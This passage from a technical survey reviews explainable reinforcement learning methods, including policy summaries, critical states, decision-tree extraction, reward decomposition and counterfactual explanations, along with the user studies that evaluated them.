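2. At each step, calculate I(s) from the agent's Q-values.
3. If the summary has fewer than five clips, add one for this state. If it is full, find the clip with the lowest importance, and replace it if the new state scores higher.
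4. Let the game run for 10 more states, then save the latest 40 as the clip. The viewer sees what led up to the decision and what followed.
5. After choosing a state, don't consider the next 50, so that clips don't overlap.

Suppose the summary's clips have importances of 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2. A clip of a new state with an importance of 4.5 would replace the clip with an importance of 2. Because of the last step, the summary misses a danger that arises 20 states after a chosen state, which is too late to appear in that state's clip and too early to get its own.

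The five most important states may all be alike, so a second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar clip instead of the least important one. If the new state, with importance 4.5, is another near miss during overtaking, and the clip with importance 5 already shows one, the summary stays the same. It keeps the clip with importance 2, which might show the truck joining a motorway.

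Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three Ms. Pac-Man agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, without seeing the scores, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents for each correct choice.

| Comparison | Participants | Odds ratio for choosing the better agent |
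|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against the first clips of play | 40 | 12.09 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 40 | 2.38 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips, second experiment | 48 | 3.06 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | 48 | 5.15 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS, two weakest agents only | 48 | 4.2 |

If people chose correctly 60% of the time with random clips, an odds ratio of 2.38 would raise that to 78%, and an odds ratio of 5.15 would raise it to 89%. Clips from the start of play were especially misleading when people compared the strongest agent with the weakest, perhaps because the strongest took more risks early on. People's confidence was not a reliable sign of their accuracy. In the first experiment, they compared the two strongest agents more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but were no more confident.

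This is good evidence that well-chosen clips show how skilled an agent is. But average scores alone would be enough to rank these agents, and an auditor mostly needs to find faults that don't show up in an average score.

### Dangers missing from the Q-values

HIGHLIGHTS calculates a state's importance from the agent's own Q-values, so it leaves out dangers the agent hasn't learned about. Suppose the truck approaches a stationary vehicle, but its network responds as if the road were empty. It gives overtaking a Q-value of 9, keeping the lane 10 and braking 8, so the importance is 2, lower than for the slow car. Suppose also that keeping the lane would cause a crash and has a true value of −5, while the other two values are right. The true importance is then 14, but the summary would show the truck passing slow cars and omit the crash.

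Amir and Amir acknowledge that agents that perform poorly may not recognise the states that people consider important, and suggest combining the importance scores of several agents. This helps only if at least one of those agents has learned about the danger. An auditor with an ensemble could also add clips from the states where its members disagree most, since such disagreement made Hoel and colleagues' truck brake for a stationary vehicle.

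The clips also come from simulations, so they can't show a situation that the simulations never produce. A HIGHLIGHTS summary of the CoinRun agent, made from ordinary levels, would show it jumping over enemies and reaching the coin.

Another problem is that the formula depends on the worst action, even if no sensible agent would take it. Later work often uses the gap between the best and second-best Q-values instead, which is 9 − 8 = 1 for the truck. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) uses this gap and combines clips with a breakdown of Q-values by reward type.

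Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, use a wider range of criteria to choose clips. Besides value estimates, their method uses records of how often the agent visited each state, which actions it took there and what happened next. Because visit counts don't depend on the agent's judgement of danger, a rare encounter with a stationary vehicle could enter the summary even if the Q-values looked ordinary, provided it occurred at least once in the recorded data. Sequeira and Gervasio also object that earlier user studies looked mainly at whether people could tell how skilled an agent was.

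### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, argue that a person can learn something from what a policy fails to treat as important. They define critical states in two ways. In the first, a state is critical if the policy's action probabilities have low entropy:

−Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s) < t

Here t is a threshold that the designer chooses. With three actions, the entropy is 1.10 if the policy picks them equally often, and 0.11 if it picks one of them 98% of the time. In the second definition, a state is critical if the best action is much better than a random one:

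max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

For the truck, this is 9 − 7.67 = 1.33.

The entropy definition fails for nearly deterministic policies, because every state looks critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their agents with a method that rewards random behaviour as well as high returns, so that the policy is nearly deterministic only where the choice of action matters. Even then, they found Q-values more reliable than entropy.

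Suppose a person has watched the policy act in the states it treats as critical, and has approved what it did. While supervising it, they can leave the agent alone when they don't think the choice of action matters. When they think it does matter, they can trust the policy if they have seen it handle similar states, but should take control if none of the critical states were similar. For example, a passenger who has only seen a car stop for pedestrians at marked crossings should be ready to brake for one who crosses elsewhere.

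This argument holds only if people notice what is missing. Huang and colleagues tested that with 72 people and the game Pong, using hand-built sets of critical states. One set was correct, and each of the others contained one error. A comparison group learned only that the policy won 95% of its games. Seeing a wrong action clearly reduced people's trust, but a missing critical state did not. People who saw sets with missing or unnecessary states took control slightly more often, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.11).

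Almost half of those who saw the correct set still took control in a state like one the policy had just handled well. With about 12 people per group, the study could have missed moderate effects, but it gives little reason to expect an operator to spot a gap in a summary. In a second study with two Pong policies, one trained far more than the other, Sequeira and Gervasio report that seeing critical states led people to an appropriate level of trust.

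### Examples from which a viewer can predict the rest

A summary could instead aim to let the viewer predict what the agent will do in situations the summary doesn't show. The designer then needs a model of how people generalise from examples. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz et al., 2019) compares two such models.

In imitation learning, the viewer assumes that the agent will do what it did in the most similar example. In inverse reinforcement learning, the viewer infers the agent's goal and uses it to predict what the agent will do. Suppose a summary shows the truck overtaking a car travelling at 15 metres per second. An imitating viewer would expect the truck to overtake other cars at about that speed. A viewer who infers goals might conclude that the truck's goal is to go fast, and would also expect it to avoid a lane that ends in a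 queue.

For either model, a program searches for the k examples from which a simulated viewer best reconstructs the policy. Lage and colleagues tried this on a grid of coloured tiles and on a simulator of HIV treatment. They then asked 147 people to predict an agent's actions in nine new states after seeing one of the two kinds of summary. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

| Task | Simulated viewer, matching summary | Simulated viewer, other summary | People, imitation summary | People, goal summary | Guessing |
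|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 67–78% | 33% | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Coloured grid | 78–100% | 11–22% | 38% | 37% | 20% |

The assumption about how a viewer reasons from a summary made a large difference in simulation, but a smaller one with people. On the HIV task, 78% of participants described matching new patients to similar examples, and they did better with the summary designed for matching. On the grid task, 27% described inferring a goal and 15% described matching. The type of summary made no difference there, but participants who inferred a goal got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who matched.

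Some participants also concluded that the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions explained that it responded only to tile colours. Each group's average score was below 50%, even though participants had 12 or 24 examples in front of them and no time pressure. An auditor should therefore not assume that someone who has watched a summary can predict what the agent will do next.

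### Showing where two agents disagree

Someone choosing between two agents needs to know where they differ. Separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries may not show this, because the same states are often important for two competent agents, and both act the same way in them. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) instead summarise both agents together.

Their program, DISAGREEMENTS, lets one agent control the game and checks which action the other would take in each state. When the actions differ, the program runs the second agent from that state for a few steps, records where it ends up, and then returns to the first agent's game. It later repeats the process with the roles swapped.

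There are usually too many disagreements to show, so the program ranks them by their consequences. It first puts each agent's Q-values on a scale from 0 to 1. It then adds up both agents' values for the state where each branch ends, and takes the difference:

importance = |V(end of first branch) − V(end of second branch)|

Suppose one agent overtakes and the other stays in its lane. If they value the first outcome at 0.9 and 0.8 and the second at 0.6 and 0.5, the importance is 1.7 − 1.1 = 0.6. If instead one passes on the left and the other on the right, but both end up in the same place, the importance is 0.

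Amitai and Amir asked 74 people to pick the better of two agents in Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. The three agents averaged about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. For all three pairs, people who saw where the agents disagreed chose correctly significantly more often than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries. Some people in the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the strongest agent looked indecisive, probably because one clip showed it hopping back and forth between logs.

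A second study asked 45 people which of two simulated drivers had more of a given trait. Disagreements gave a significant advantage for only one of the two pairs of drivers. Much of that advantage arose because every clip in one HIGHLIGHTS summary happened to show the driver in the bottom lane. Neither study found a significant difference in how confident or satisfied people were.

The ranking still relies on the agents' own value estimates. If neither agent has learned about a danger, they may both choose the same wrong action, which produces no clip, or choose different actions and give both outcomes a high value.

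### Noticing that an update made the policy worse

A developer often needs to compare a policy with its previous version. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied whether people notice when an update has made a policy worse. Participants watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a small grid, corrected its mistakes, and then saw an updated agent. The program chose the update from six ready-made policies, picking the one that agreed best with the corrections. Each person completed five rounds, and 280 people remained in the analysis.

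One group only learned that the agent had changed, and the program adopted every update automatically. The others watched the old and new policies side by side and decided which to keep. They watched the policies on the board they had just corrected, a random board, or the board where the policies' scores differed most. The researchers then checked which policy was better on average across 18 boards.

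In the group without a choice, 65% of updates improved the average score, so assuming that updates help would often have been wrong. When an update was harmful, people who saw the board with the largest difference chose the better policy 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the board they had corrected, even though the instructions warned that updates could make the agent worse. But when an update helped on the board people had corrected, 89.8% of those who had seen that board chose correctly, compared with 77.7% of those who had seen the board with the largest difference.

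People were about equally satisfied with the three kinds of demonstration, so asking them which they preferred would not have revealed the difference. A developer who replays the case that prompted a fix may reassure users without showing them anything the fix broke elsewhere.

However, the program had to score both policies to find the most revealing board, so it could have reported which one scored higher. The demonstrations would be more useful when the score doesn't fully capture what people want, but then the largest difference in score might not be the difference that matters to them.

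### Deciding when to take over

Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, design summaries for an operator who can take control for a limited time, with some penalty for doing so. They argue that a summary meant to reconstruct the whole policy may waste space on behaviour that matters little to the operator's decision. A car's erratic lane changes on an empty road are easy to reconstruct from examples, but they give the operator little reason to take over.

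They propose three ways to score a candidate summary. Two involve training ensembles to estimate the agent's Q-values. The third trains a classifier on the summary alone, then checks how well it predicts the agent's actions in other episodes:

score = average of ln P(action the agent took | state)

The score is −0.11 if the classifier gives each of the agent's actions a probability of 0.9, and −0.69 if it gives each a probability of 0.5. There are too many possible summaries to try them all, so a genetic algorithm repeatedly combines parts of the better ones. The researchers tested only this third score in the takeover study, although it too rewards reconstruction.

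The test agent drove a simulated car on a four-lane highway. In three lanes it followed a well-trained policy, but in the leftmost lane it only accelerated or only braked. Participants watched five episodes, then saw pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take control. Five of their ten answers counted. Among 160 people, those who had seen a high-scoring summary did better than those who had seen a low-scoring one (p = 0.02).

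The study compared the method with a summary that scored badly, not with random clips or HIGHLIGHTS, so the result doesn't show that the method improves on simpler ones. The scenes were also paused, whereas an operator on a real road would have to decide while the car was moving. In a pilot study, people who saw a collision in a summary tended to associate the agent with other collision scenes, regardless of its speed and lane changes, so one dramatic clip can distract people from the pattern they need to learn.

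### Copying a policy into a decision tree

Instead of showing examples, a developer can train a simpler, readable model to imitate the network. One such model is a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of questions, such as "Is the car ahead less than 40 metres away?" and "Is it slower than 20 metres per second?"

The simplest way to make one is to record what the network does and fit a tree to the recording. But the tree will make some mistakes, and these lead to states that the network never visited, for which the recording has no answers. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, deal with this in their algorithm, VIPER:

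1. Run the network for a number of episodes, and record each state and the action it chose.
2. Give each state a weight equal to the network's value for it minus the Q-value of the worst action. If the network always takes its best action, this is the same as importance in HIGHLIGHTS.
3. Draw a new dataset from the recording, picking states in proportion to their weights. The truck behind the slow car has a weight of 3, so it appears about 15 times as often as a state on an empty road with a weight of 0.2.
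4. Fit a decision tree to this dataset.
5. Let the tree control the agent, record the states it reaches, and label each with the action the network would have taken. Add these to the recording.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 several times, and keep the tree that performs best.

For a policy without Q-values, such as a PPO actor, the algorithm uses the logarithm of each action's probability instead.

The resulting trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and played perfectly on cart-pole (the pole-balancing task), a simplified Pong, and Atari Pong. The Atari tree received the positions of the ball and paddles, not the image. The trees were about a tenth the size of those from an earlier method that ignores the Q-values. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) later showed that VIPER's trees don't give the best possible performance for their size.

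A person can follow a single decision in such a tree, which takes about nine questions if the tree is balanced, but few people could read all 1,000 nodes. In a study of a game like Pac-Man, *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that users rated a VIPER-based explanation as less complete, less satisfying and harder to understand than one that picked out the agent's strategic states.

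Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees because a computer can check them. A tree divides the possible states into regions and assigns one action to each. In the simplified Pong, the ball's movement within each region follows linear equations, so a solver can search every possible starting position at once for one that leads to a miss. The solver found one, and the researchers fixed the problem by making the paddle slightly longer. They could then prove that the tree never loses. The proof doesn't cover the network, so it protects users only if the developer deploys the tree instead.

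### Why high agreement can miss a rare failure

A copy's fidelity is usually measured by how often it picks the same action as the network, but a copy with higher agreement can perform worse. Suppose two trees imitate the truck's policy over 1,000 decisions. The first agrees with the network 99.9% of the time, but the one time it differs, it fails to brake, crashes and loses 14 points of return. The second agrees only 70% of the time, but each of its 300 differences is a choice of lane that is worse by 0.02 points, so it loses 6 points in total and drives almost as well as the original.

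Bastani and colleagues prove that extreme cases of this exist. In their example, one policy disagrees with the original in a share of steps that shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer, yet receives no reward, while another disagrees in a fixed share of steps and receives almost the maximum. Weighting mistakes by how much reward they lose ranks the two correctly. They also prove a performance guarantee for this weighting, but it doesn't extend to decision trees, which need a different training procedure.

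VIPER's weights come from the network's Q-values, so it can miss the same failures as HIGHLIGHTS. If the network doesn't distinguish the stationary vehicle from empty road, that state gets a low weight, and training barely penalises the tree for departing from the network's behaviour there. The tree might brake where the network wouldn't, and an auditor who examined only the tree would conclude that the truck was safe.

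Rare situations may also be absent from the test. If one decision in 10,000 involves a stationary vehicle, there is about a 90% chance that a random sample of 1,000 decisions contains none. An auditor should therefore report agreement separately for dangerous situations, and create those situations if the logs don't contain enough of them.

### Rules and descriptions in words

*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that describes when an agent takes each action, then tests the descriptions by turning them back into rules that can control the agent. The method sorts each measurement into levels such as low, medium and high. For each action, it groups similar states and lists the conditions that the common ones share. One agent adjusts the tilt of mobile phone antennas. According to part of its description,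 it tilts an antenna upwards when interference is below medium, throughput is low, and several other conditions hold.

On Mountain Car, rules with five levels matched 91.6% of the network's recorded actions and completed the task in some episodes. On cart-pole, rules with two levels matched 73% of actions on average, but earned only 17% of the highest score in the experiments. Terra and colleagues explain that a few wrong actions in critical states could ruin an episode. The antenna results show that agreement with the network can be only loosely related to performance.

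| Policy for the antennas | Agreement with the network | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 100% | 0.554 |
| Rules with two levels | 70.4% | 0.544 |
| Rules from an older method, two levels | 72.0% | 0.527 |
| Rules with six levels | 78.9% | 0.497 |
| Rules with six levels, adjusted for fidelity | 80.2% | 0.505 |

Of the four sets of rules, the one that agreed least with the network earned the most. The differences are small and come from one simulator, but a developer who chose rules by agreement alone would have picked a worse controller. For an auditor who wants to know what the network does, the rules with 80.2% agreement are the better description, though they mispredict about one in five of its decisions.

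Rules that look sensible can describe even less of the behaviour. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, extracted logical rules from two robots that fetch shelves in a simulated warehouse. One rule has a robot turn right when it is carrying a requested shelf and the delivery point is to the east. Their main measure, the activation rate, is the share of an agent's actions that the rules would also have recommended:

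activation rate = actions the rules also recommend / all actions the agent took

The rules accounted for about 8% of the robots' actions early in training and almost 30% at the end. Even these low figures come from a lenient measure. It doesn't penalise a rule for recommending an action that the agent didn't take, so a rule that always recommended going forward would score 100% for that action.

In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) use a language model to search for patterns in an agent's behaviour. Their program translates each observation and action into a sentence, collects 50 episodes, and prompts the model to summarise the agent's policy. It generates ten summaries and compares their meaning numerically. It then picks one at a medium distance from the average, because the closest summaries tend to be too general and the furthest too specific.

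The researchers tested this on seven agents in small grid worlds. According to the summary for an agent that had to find a key and unlock a door, it usually finished in 15 to 25 steps, and the measured average was 20.25. The summaries largely matched those of six experts and contained no significant fabrications. In a user study, people preferred the summaries to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos and identified agents from them at least as well as from the videos. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo, which is much weaker than current models, so a newer model might find patterns it missed.

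However, a better model can't determine which summary is correct when the recordings fit more than one. For example, recordings of 50 ordinary CoinRun episodes would fit both a summary in which the agent runs to the coin and one in which it runs to the wall.

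## Why this action and not another?

Someone who has watched the truck pull out may want to know why it overtook instead of staying in its lane. An answer can report what the agent's network computed for the two actions or what tends to happen after each, and these can differ. For the truck that failed to recognise a stationary vehicle, a faithful report of the Q-values would make staying in the lane look safe. A video of what happened next would show the crash but not why the truck stayed in its lane.

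### One Q-value per type of reward

Most reward functions add up several things that a designer cares about. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), keep them separate. The agent learns one Q-value for each type of reward c, and picks the action with the highest sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Suppose a new version of the truck has separate rewards for progress, lane changes and collisions.

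| Type of reward | Overtake | Keep lane | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 13 | 9 | +4 |
| Lane change | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Collision risk | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Total | 9 | 8 | +1 |

Overtaking's total is higher by 1, but only the parts show that this is because of progress, despite a larger predicted penalty for collisions.

Some reward functions have more than ten types of reward, so the method also finds the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. It adds advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds that of the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages total 3 and progress is worth 4, so progress alone is enough to explain the choice.

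The program then looks for the disadvantages that make every advantage in this set necessary. It adds up all but the smallest advantage and finds the fewest disadvantages whose total exceeds that sum. Progress is the only advantage in the set here, so the sum is 0 and one disadvantage is enough. The program picks the larger one. The resulting explanation is that the truck overtakes to make progress, despite the collision risk.

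The explanation isn't always short. If the designer had split progress into speed (+2.5) and punctuality (+1.5), neither alone would outweigh 3. The explanation would then need both advantages and both disadvantages, even though the truck would behave the same.

### What training has to get right

A developer has to build this method into the agent before training, because nobody can recover the parts from a total of 9. The program must also record each type of reward separately.

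The training rule matters too. An older method, HRA, trains each part as if the agent cared about nothing else, with the target r_c + γ max Q_c(s′, a′). Suppose the truck is coming to a junction where it can deliver a load for a reward of 6 or refuel for a reward of 5, but not both. One part counts on the delivery and the other on the fuel, so the total before discounting is 11, which no route can earn. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead find the action a⁺ with the highest total in the next state, and use it for every part:

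target for type c = r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺)

At the junction, a⁺ is the delivery, so the total is 6. This rule provably converges to the correct value for each reward type when the agent stores its Q-values in a table. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but in a small grid world where the correct values could be calculated, the network's estimates had almost no error. The HRA agent stopped next to a treasure and pushed against a wall until the episode ended, because its total for pushing the wall included both the treasure and some gold elsewhere, while its total for taking the treasure included only the treasure.

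*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* uses HRA and describes reward decomposition as faithful to the agent's decision model. This is true in that the agent chooses an action by summing exactly these component values, but the values may not match the returns it will get. The driving agents in the study had separate values for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping right, but none for crashing, so a viewer couldn't see collision risk as a separate reason for an action.

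*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the idea to actor-critic methods. In these agents, the parts explain the critic's estimate, but the actor may not act in line with that estimate, as when the CoinRun agent ran through the wall.

### When the reward itself is wrong

Separate values for each type of reward can reveal that one outweighs the others. Juozapaitis and colleagues examined an agent that lands a simulated rocket. Its reward included shaping terms, which are extra rewards that guide learning, such as one for getting closer to the landing pad. They expected the crash penalty to matter most near the ground, but the shaping terms for speed and distance determined the action. In an HRA agent, they also found large positive values for types of reward that can only be negative. They traced this error, which would have been hard to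 notice in a single total, to the algorithm that adjusts the weights.

However, the method can't show a reward that the designer forgot. If the truck's reward has no penalty for tailgating, tailgating will never appear in the explanation. The method also can't show how large a reward should have been. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned benchmark of agents with deliberate faults. One agent's reward for a large treasure is 1.5 instead of 10, so it stays near the small treasures. A decomposition would show the low value accurately, but only someone who knew the intended value would see the mistake.

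The labels can mislead even when the reward is right, because they come from the reward function and don't show what the network responds to. For the CoinRun agent, a decomposition would have a single part, labelled "coin", although the agent's critic assigned high value to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there.

### Changing the picture to change the action

Another way to answer the question is to describe a situation in which the agent would have acted differently. For example, the truck would have stayed in its lane if the car ahead had been faster. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) defines a counterfactual state as a minimally changed version of the current state in which the agent picks a different action. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*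 (2022) found few methods for generating such states, and Saulières still calls them under-represented in the field.

Olson and colleagues generate the states as pictures, using networks trained on recordings of an Atari agent's play.

1. An encoder compresses the frame into 16 numbers. Another network tries to predict the agent's action probabilities from these numbers, and the encoder learns to make that impossible. The numbers then describe only what is unrelated to the action.
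2. A generator learns to redraw the frame from the 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities. It has to get everything related to the action from the probabilities.
3. To find realistic probabilities for a different action a′, the program compresses the agent's last hidden layer into a point w₀. It then searches for a point w that minimises ‖w − w₀‖² + ln(1 − π(a′|w)).
4. The generator redraws the original frame with the new probabilities.

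In the third step, the squared distance keeps the change small, and the logarithmic term falls as a′ becomes more likely. Raising the probability of a′ from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers that term by 2.2, so it reduces the total as long as the squared distance grows by less than 2.2.

No step checks whether the finished picture changes the agent's action. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023), which Olson co-wrote, ran this check on five agents and found that they took the intended action in only 17–28% of cases. The two Space Invaders agents did so in 17% and 18% of cases, about the same as picking at random from six actions.

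The paper's own method had a success rate of 46–70%. It sorts frames by the action the agent takes and trains a generator to turn a frame from one group into a frame from another. A second network predicts whether the result is real and which group it belongs to. The method requires only frames and actions, so an auditor could use it without the agent's weights. The success rates of both methods may be distorted because the agents normally receive the last four frames, but the test gave them four copies of one frame, which removes all movement.

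### A Space Invaders agent that couldn't see its ship

Olson and colleagues tested their pictures on 60 people who were not machine learning experts. The researchers trained two Space Invaders agents with nearly equal scores, but hid the part of the screen with the player's ship from one agent. Participants played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent, and said which one was faulty. They then studied ten explanations per agent and noted what each agent seemed to pay attention to. After seeing a chart of their notes, they answered again.

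Half of them saw generated states. The others saw real frames, chosen from 25 million recorded ones as the closest match in which the agent acted differently.

| Result | Generated states: before | After | Real frames: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the faulty agent | 57% | 90% | 63% | 47% |
| Also named the fault | 0% | 60% | 0% | 17% |

The number of people who picked the right agent out of two rose from 17 to 27 out of 30 (57% to 90%). Rachum and colleagues describe this as a rise in "flaw identification", but the figure doesn't measure whether people could name the fault, which was harder. Guessing would get both the agent and the fault right 12.5% of the time. Practice and the chart alone can't explain the improvement, because the group with real frames had both and didn't improve.

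Huber and colleagues suggest that the encoder explains why the pictures helped even though they mostly failed to change the agent's action. The faulty agent's actions didn't depend on the ship's position, so the 16 numbers kept that position and the generator left the ship where it was in all of that agent's generated states. Viewers could therefore find the fault from what didn't move, even if the other changes were wrong. The study is good evidence that such pictures can reveal an object the agent ignores, but weak evidence that they show what would change its action. Olson and colleagues also used a stronger setting for the faulty agent to make the changes easier to see.

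The generator learns which objects appear with which actions, but not which objects cause those actions. A generator trained on ordinary CoinRun levels would probably move the coin and the wall together, so an auditor wouldn't know which one influenced the agent's action.

### Could the generated states occur?

In a separate study, 30 people rated pictures from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Generated pictures averaged 4.00 and real ones 4.97. Olson and colleagues found no statistically significant difference, but that doesn't show the two are equally realistic. Small objects such as shots sometimes disappeared from the generated pictures. One generated picture of the game Seaquest contained two submarines, although no picture in the training data did.

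A generated picture can also look perfect but show something impossible, such as a lorry in a spot it could not have reached. Real frames avoid this problem but can be too different from the original. Some real frames in the study had many more or fewer aliens, and participants said these were confusing. As with a saliency map, an auditor can treat the picture as a suggestion and test it in a simulator.

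### Playing out the other action

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a program that shows what would happen if the agent took its second-best action in the same situation. COViz forces that action in the simulator, lets the policy continue, and shows the result alongside the outcome of the agent's own choice. In the paper's driving simulation, each clip covered seven steps.

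COViz shows what happens after an action, and uses the agent's values only to choose the alternative action and the scenes worth showing. A clip can therefore expose a wrong estimate, for example by showing a crash after an action to which the network gave a high value. But a clip that is too short can miss the crash. At 25 metres per second, the truck covers 175 metres in seven seconds, so a seven-second clip would end before the truck hit a stationary vehicle 200 metres ahead. And if an action causes a crash one time in ten, a single clip will usually show no crash.

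Forcing a single action may also change little. When Amitai and colleagues chose scenes by the difference in Q-values, the two clips were almost identical because the agent went straight back to its original path. If the gap beside the truck stays open and the program makes the truck keep its lane for one second, the truck earns 0.8 and then overtakes, for a return of 0.8 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.9 instead of 9. The clip would show only a short delay, not what the truck would lose by staying behind the slow car. The researchers suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead. They also found that combining the clips with reward decomposition helped people more than either method alone.

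### Chains of cause and effect

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that answers "why" and "why not" questions in words. A developer first draws a graph of how actions affect the environment. In the paper's version of the strategy game StarCraft II, building supply depots increases the number of depots, which affects army size, which affects how many enemy units and buildings the army destroys. The program then fits equations for these links to recorded steps from training.

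Suppose a user asks why the agent built a supply depot and not a barracks. The program follows the chain from each action to the goal and reports where the two chains differ. In the paper's example, the agent has one depot and the model's target is three. The program answers that a depot is more desirable because the agent needs more of them to destroy enemy units and buildings.

The graph and its equations describe what tends to happen in the game, with a goal that the developer supplied. Neither comes from the policy's weights. In CoinRun, if the graph shows that running right leads to the coin and the coin leads to a reward, the explanation for running right would be the coin, even for an agent that ignored the coin.

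Madumal and colleagues tested the model by using it to predict the agent's next action. It was right about 95% of the time in StarCraft II, but only 57% for a simulated walking robot. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) calls the method's predictive accuracy poor. The StarCraft result is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent took its most common action.

In a study of 120 people, those who saw causal explanations scored 10.9 out of 16 when predicting the agent's next action, compared with 8.5 for those who saw only videos. "I don't know" earned half marks, so giving that answer every time would have scored 8.

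### Expected reward at each coming step

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split the Q-value by time instead of type. The network outputs the expected discounted reward for each of the next N steps, plus one number for everything later:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀] + γE[r₁] + … + γᴺ⁻¹E[rₙ₋₁] + the rest

where the last term before the rest is for step N − 1. The parts add up to the Q-value because the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations. For the original truck, with N = 4, they are as follows.

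| Action | Now | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 0 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 6.56 | 9 |
| Keep lane | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 5.25 | 8 |

Overtaking lowers the truck's reward by 0.8 at first, then raises it slightly every second afterwards. Adding up the rewards shows that the gains take seven seconds to outweigh the loss. If the truck has to leave the motorway in five seconds, a developer can see that the decision to overtake relies on rewards the truck won't receive.

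The agent computes these numbers and picks the action with the highest total, but the numbers can still be wrong. For the truck that failed to recognise a stationary vehicle, they would show steady rewards continuing past the moment of the crash. Like Q-values, they are averages, so they don't show how much the rewards could vary.

An ordinary DQN doesn't have these outputs. Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari agents to produce them, using the original agent as a teacher, with little loss of performance. An auditor who does this is explaining the retrained agent and must check separately that it acts like the original. Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, explain actions by their expected future outcomes over time.

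### Videos of similar situations from training

A developer who has kept recordings from training can also search them for the situation most like the current one and play back what the agent did next. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with three others, and people identified agents' goals most accurately with it.

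The video shows what happened once, possibly under an earlier version of the policy or after a random exploratory action, not what the agent computes now. The choice of video also depends on how the program measures similarity. If the truck never met a stationary vehicle in training, the closest match might be an empty road, and the video would show the truck driving on safely. The program should therefore display how close the match is and warn the viewer when nothing in the recordings is close.

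## Do explanations help people understand or debug agents?

To find out whether an explanation helps people judge an agent, researchers have to set a task with a known right answer and compare people who saw the explanation with people who didn't. Few researchers do this. Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study.

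### What a study can measure

Gyevnar and Towers call an explanation actionable if it can change what people do, and list several ways to test this. The table combines their main tests with three measures from other studies: satisfaction, fault detection and repair.

| Measure | What the participant does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Rates the explanation | Records an opinion |
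| Next action | Predicts what the agent will do next | Often easy to guess, and one action reveals little about a long task |
| Goal | Picks the agent's goal from a list | Needs several agents trained for known goals |
| Sub-goal | Predicts what the agent will try to do over the next few steps | Nobody has an agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Counterfactual | Finds a change that would make the agent act differently | The smallest such change takes a lot of computation to verify |
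| Fault detection | Finds the faulty agent or what triggers the fault | Needs faults that researchers have planted |
| Repair | Fixes the agent | Also depends on engineering skill |
| Team performance | Completes a task with the agent | A team can do well without any explanation |

A good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on another. If a display shows that the truck is about to overtake, people can predict its next action perfectly without knowing whether it pulls out only behind slow cars or behind any vehicle. Someone who has watched the CoinRun agent for a minute could probably predict that it will keep running right, but might still mistakenly think its goal is the coin. A developer who knows that the agent has learned the wrong goal still has to work out how to change the training.

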